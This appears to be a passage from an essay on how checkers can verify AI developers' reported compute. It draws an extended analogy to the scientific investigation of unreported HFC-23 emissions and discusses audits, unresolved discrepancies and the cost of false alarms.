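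The checker should first ask an open question, such as which capacity the report excludes and why, without revealing the size of the difference. A developer that knows the checker is looking for 500,000 H100e can fit its explanation to that number. The answer should include amounts and dates. If the developer says 300,000 H100e were waiting for power on December 31, the utility should have a record of a later connection date, and the cloud provider should have records of when the chips passed their tests.

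### How scientists investigated missing HFC-23 emissions

Atmospheric chemists have spent years studying a disagreement of this kind involving HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for nonstick plastics, and factories can destroy it by burning it. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and India ordered its HCFC-22 producers to destroy all the HFC-23 they generate from October 2016.

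In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) compared two estimates of global HFC-23 emissions. They calculated the first from reports, by multiplying HCFC-22 production in developing countries by the usual share of HFC-23 by-product, subtracting reported destruction and adding the emissions that developed countries reported. For the second, they measured the gas's concentration at five remote stations, from Ireland to Tasmania, and used an atmospheric model to calculate the emissions that would produce those measurements.

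The emissions estimate from atmospheric measurements is simple enough to check by hand. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2018 the concentration rose by 1.1 parts per trillion, or about 13,600 tonnes. The gas lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere, so roughly 1,700 tonnes of the gas already there also broke down that year. Adding the two amounts gives emissions of about 15,300 tonnes, close to the full model's estimate of 15,900 ± 900 tonnes.

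According to the reports, emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. The measurements implied about 14,900 tonnes in 2017, and the 2018 figure was the highest on record. A measurement error of about 6% is far too small to explain a sixfold difference. The method also had a good record, with measured and expected emissions differing by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, written for the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls the gas.

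Stanley and colleagues then narrowed down the cause by calculating how large a rise in emissions each alternative explanation would require. If China's cuts were real, emissions would have had to rise by 780% in developed countries, or by 690% in India, between 2015 and 2017.

*A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for the source of the gas using air sampled every two hours at a station on a South Korean island. A weather model traced each sample's path back 20 days. Emissions from eastern China rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019, and the region accounted for about 47% of the global discrepancy from 2015 to 2019.

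Either secret factories were making HCFC-22 or known factories weren't destroying as much HFC-23 as they reported. Park and colleagues thought secret factories less likely, for three reasons:

- The emissions came from around the known factories.
- Secret factories in eastern China would have had to make about 977,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 over five years, more than the region's entire reported output for 2018. But measured emissions of HCFC-22 itself matched the official inventory.
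- Dividing global HFC-23 emissions according to each region's reported HCFC-22 production gave about the right figure for eastern China.

They also found a possible innocent cause for an earlier mismatch, in 2012–2014, when measured emissions in eastern China were lower than expected. Companies with headquarters there may have recorded production at those headquarters that took place at branch factories elsewhere. A developer could make the same mistake with compute, and a checker would then find the reported figure too high at one site and too low at another.

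Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, checked whether other sources could account for the gap. Even with the highest published estimates for several other industrial processes and for reactions in the atmosphere, expected emissions for 2021 came to only 4,600 tonnes, while the measurements implied 15,500 tonnes.

Another team tested a single factory in the Netherlands with the company's cooperation. The researchers released a known amount of a harmless tracer gas beside the plant, then measured both the tracer and the plant's HFC-23 at a tower about 25 kilometers away. They used the share of the tracer that reached the tower to convert the HFC-23 reading into emissions. University of Bristol's *Chemical industry failing to stop emissions of super-strong greenhouse gas HFC-23* reports that emissions were higher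 than the factory had stated but that its destruction equipment worked. The researchers calculated that global emissions would fall by at least 85% if every factory controlled its emissions as well as this one. Someone checking a developer's reported compute could similarly have the developer run a known job and measure how the site's power readings change.

Global HFC-23 emissions fell after 2019, and by 2023 they were 16% below their peak. Eastern China accounts for about 80% of the decline. According to *A review of current understanding of HFC-23 emissions and contributing source processes*, China introduced a rule on HFC-23 by-product emissions in September 2021. But emissions in eastern China had already dropped in 2020, so the rule can't explain the whole decline.

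Most of the gap remains. The Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts annual emissions at 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes based on reports and other known sources, and at 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes based on measurements. It says the difference of about 10,000 tonnes "cannot currently be explained" and questions whether countries' reports are complete.

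The main obstacle is a lack of local evidence. Regional measurements covered only 43% of global HFC-23 emissions in 2023, and none since 2019 cover India, Russia or the United States. Countries must report their emissions, but reporting how much HFC-23 their factories generate is voluntary, and the treaty's secretariat doesn't publish that figure by country. Outsiders therefore can't work out the share each country claims to destroy. A compute law that required only a companywide total would create the same problem.

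### Detailed records or an unresolved difference

An auditor with access can use records instead of estimates, including serial numbers, job logs and the provider's usage data. The auditor can also have the developer rerun some of its declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which can test many kinds of claim. For example, an engineer at the site will usually know whether its chips were running in December.

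Checkers without inside access have to stop before they can fully explain the difference between a report and the outside evidence. They should publish the difference as a range, along with the explanations they tested, how much each one accounted for, and what evidence would settle the rest. They should also say whether the developer or a supplier declined to answer. They should call the result "unresolved", because the evidence doesn't support calling it a misstatement. They can then revisit it each quarter as new evidence appears.

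### Wrong reports that pass every check

These steps begin only when a report disagrees with the outside evidence, so they miss the false reports that agree with it. A developer can move work between categories without changing its total, as OpenAI did when it shifted GPUs between models.

Errors can also cancel out. A developer might omit a site with 100,000 H100e and count another 100,000 H100e that are still in boxes. Checking each site on the developer's list would catch the boxed chips but not the omitted site.

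It can be hard to notice that two sources have a common origin. For example, Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic can't confirm OpenAI's memo, because Epoch started from that memo. Epoch's estimates for the Amazon campuses would be a better test, since they don't depend on what OpenAI believed about a competitor.

### What a false alarm costs an honest developer

An honest developer under investigation has to pull engineers off their work, disclose confidential contracts and perhaps explain itself to investors. An explanation it offers in good faith can still be wrong, and an article in the Journal of Accountancy warns that testing a plausible but incorrect answer can lead auditors into costly and unnecessary work.

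At the usual error rates, if one report in ten were wrong by the smallest detectable amount, more than a third of the flagged reports would be accurate. Publicity would make this problem worse. For example, people around the world doubted DeepSeek's training figures even though the figures were consistent with the arithmetic.

Frequent false alarms could also make agreement between a report and outside estimates weaker evidence that the report is accurate. A developer whose accurate figures keep triggering inquiries may start choosing definitions that bring its report closer to published estimates.

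A regulator can limit these harms by keeping the first four steps confidential and sending the same routine questions to every developer, so that receiving them doesn't signal suspicion. Once the developer has answered, the checker should show it the expected figure and the inputs used to calculate that figure. An honest developer can often spot a mistake in the inputs, such as a wrong price or a building counted before it has power, and correcting it will prevent the same false alarm next quarter.
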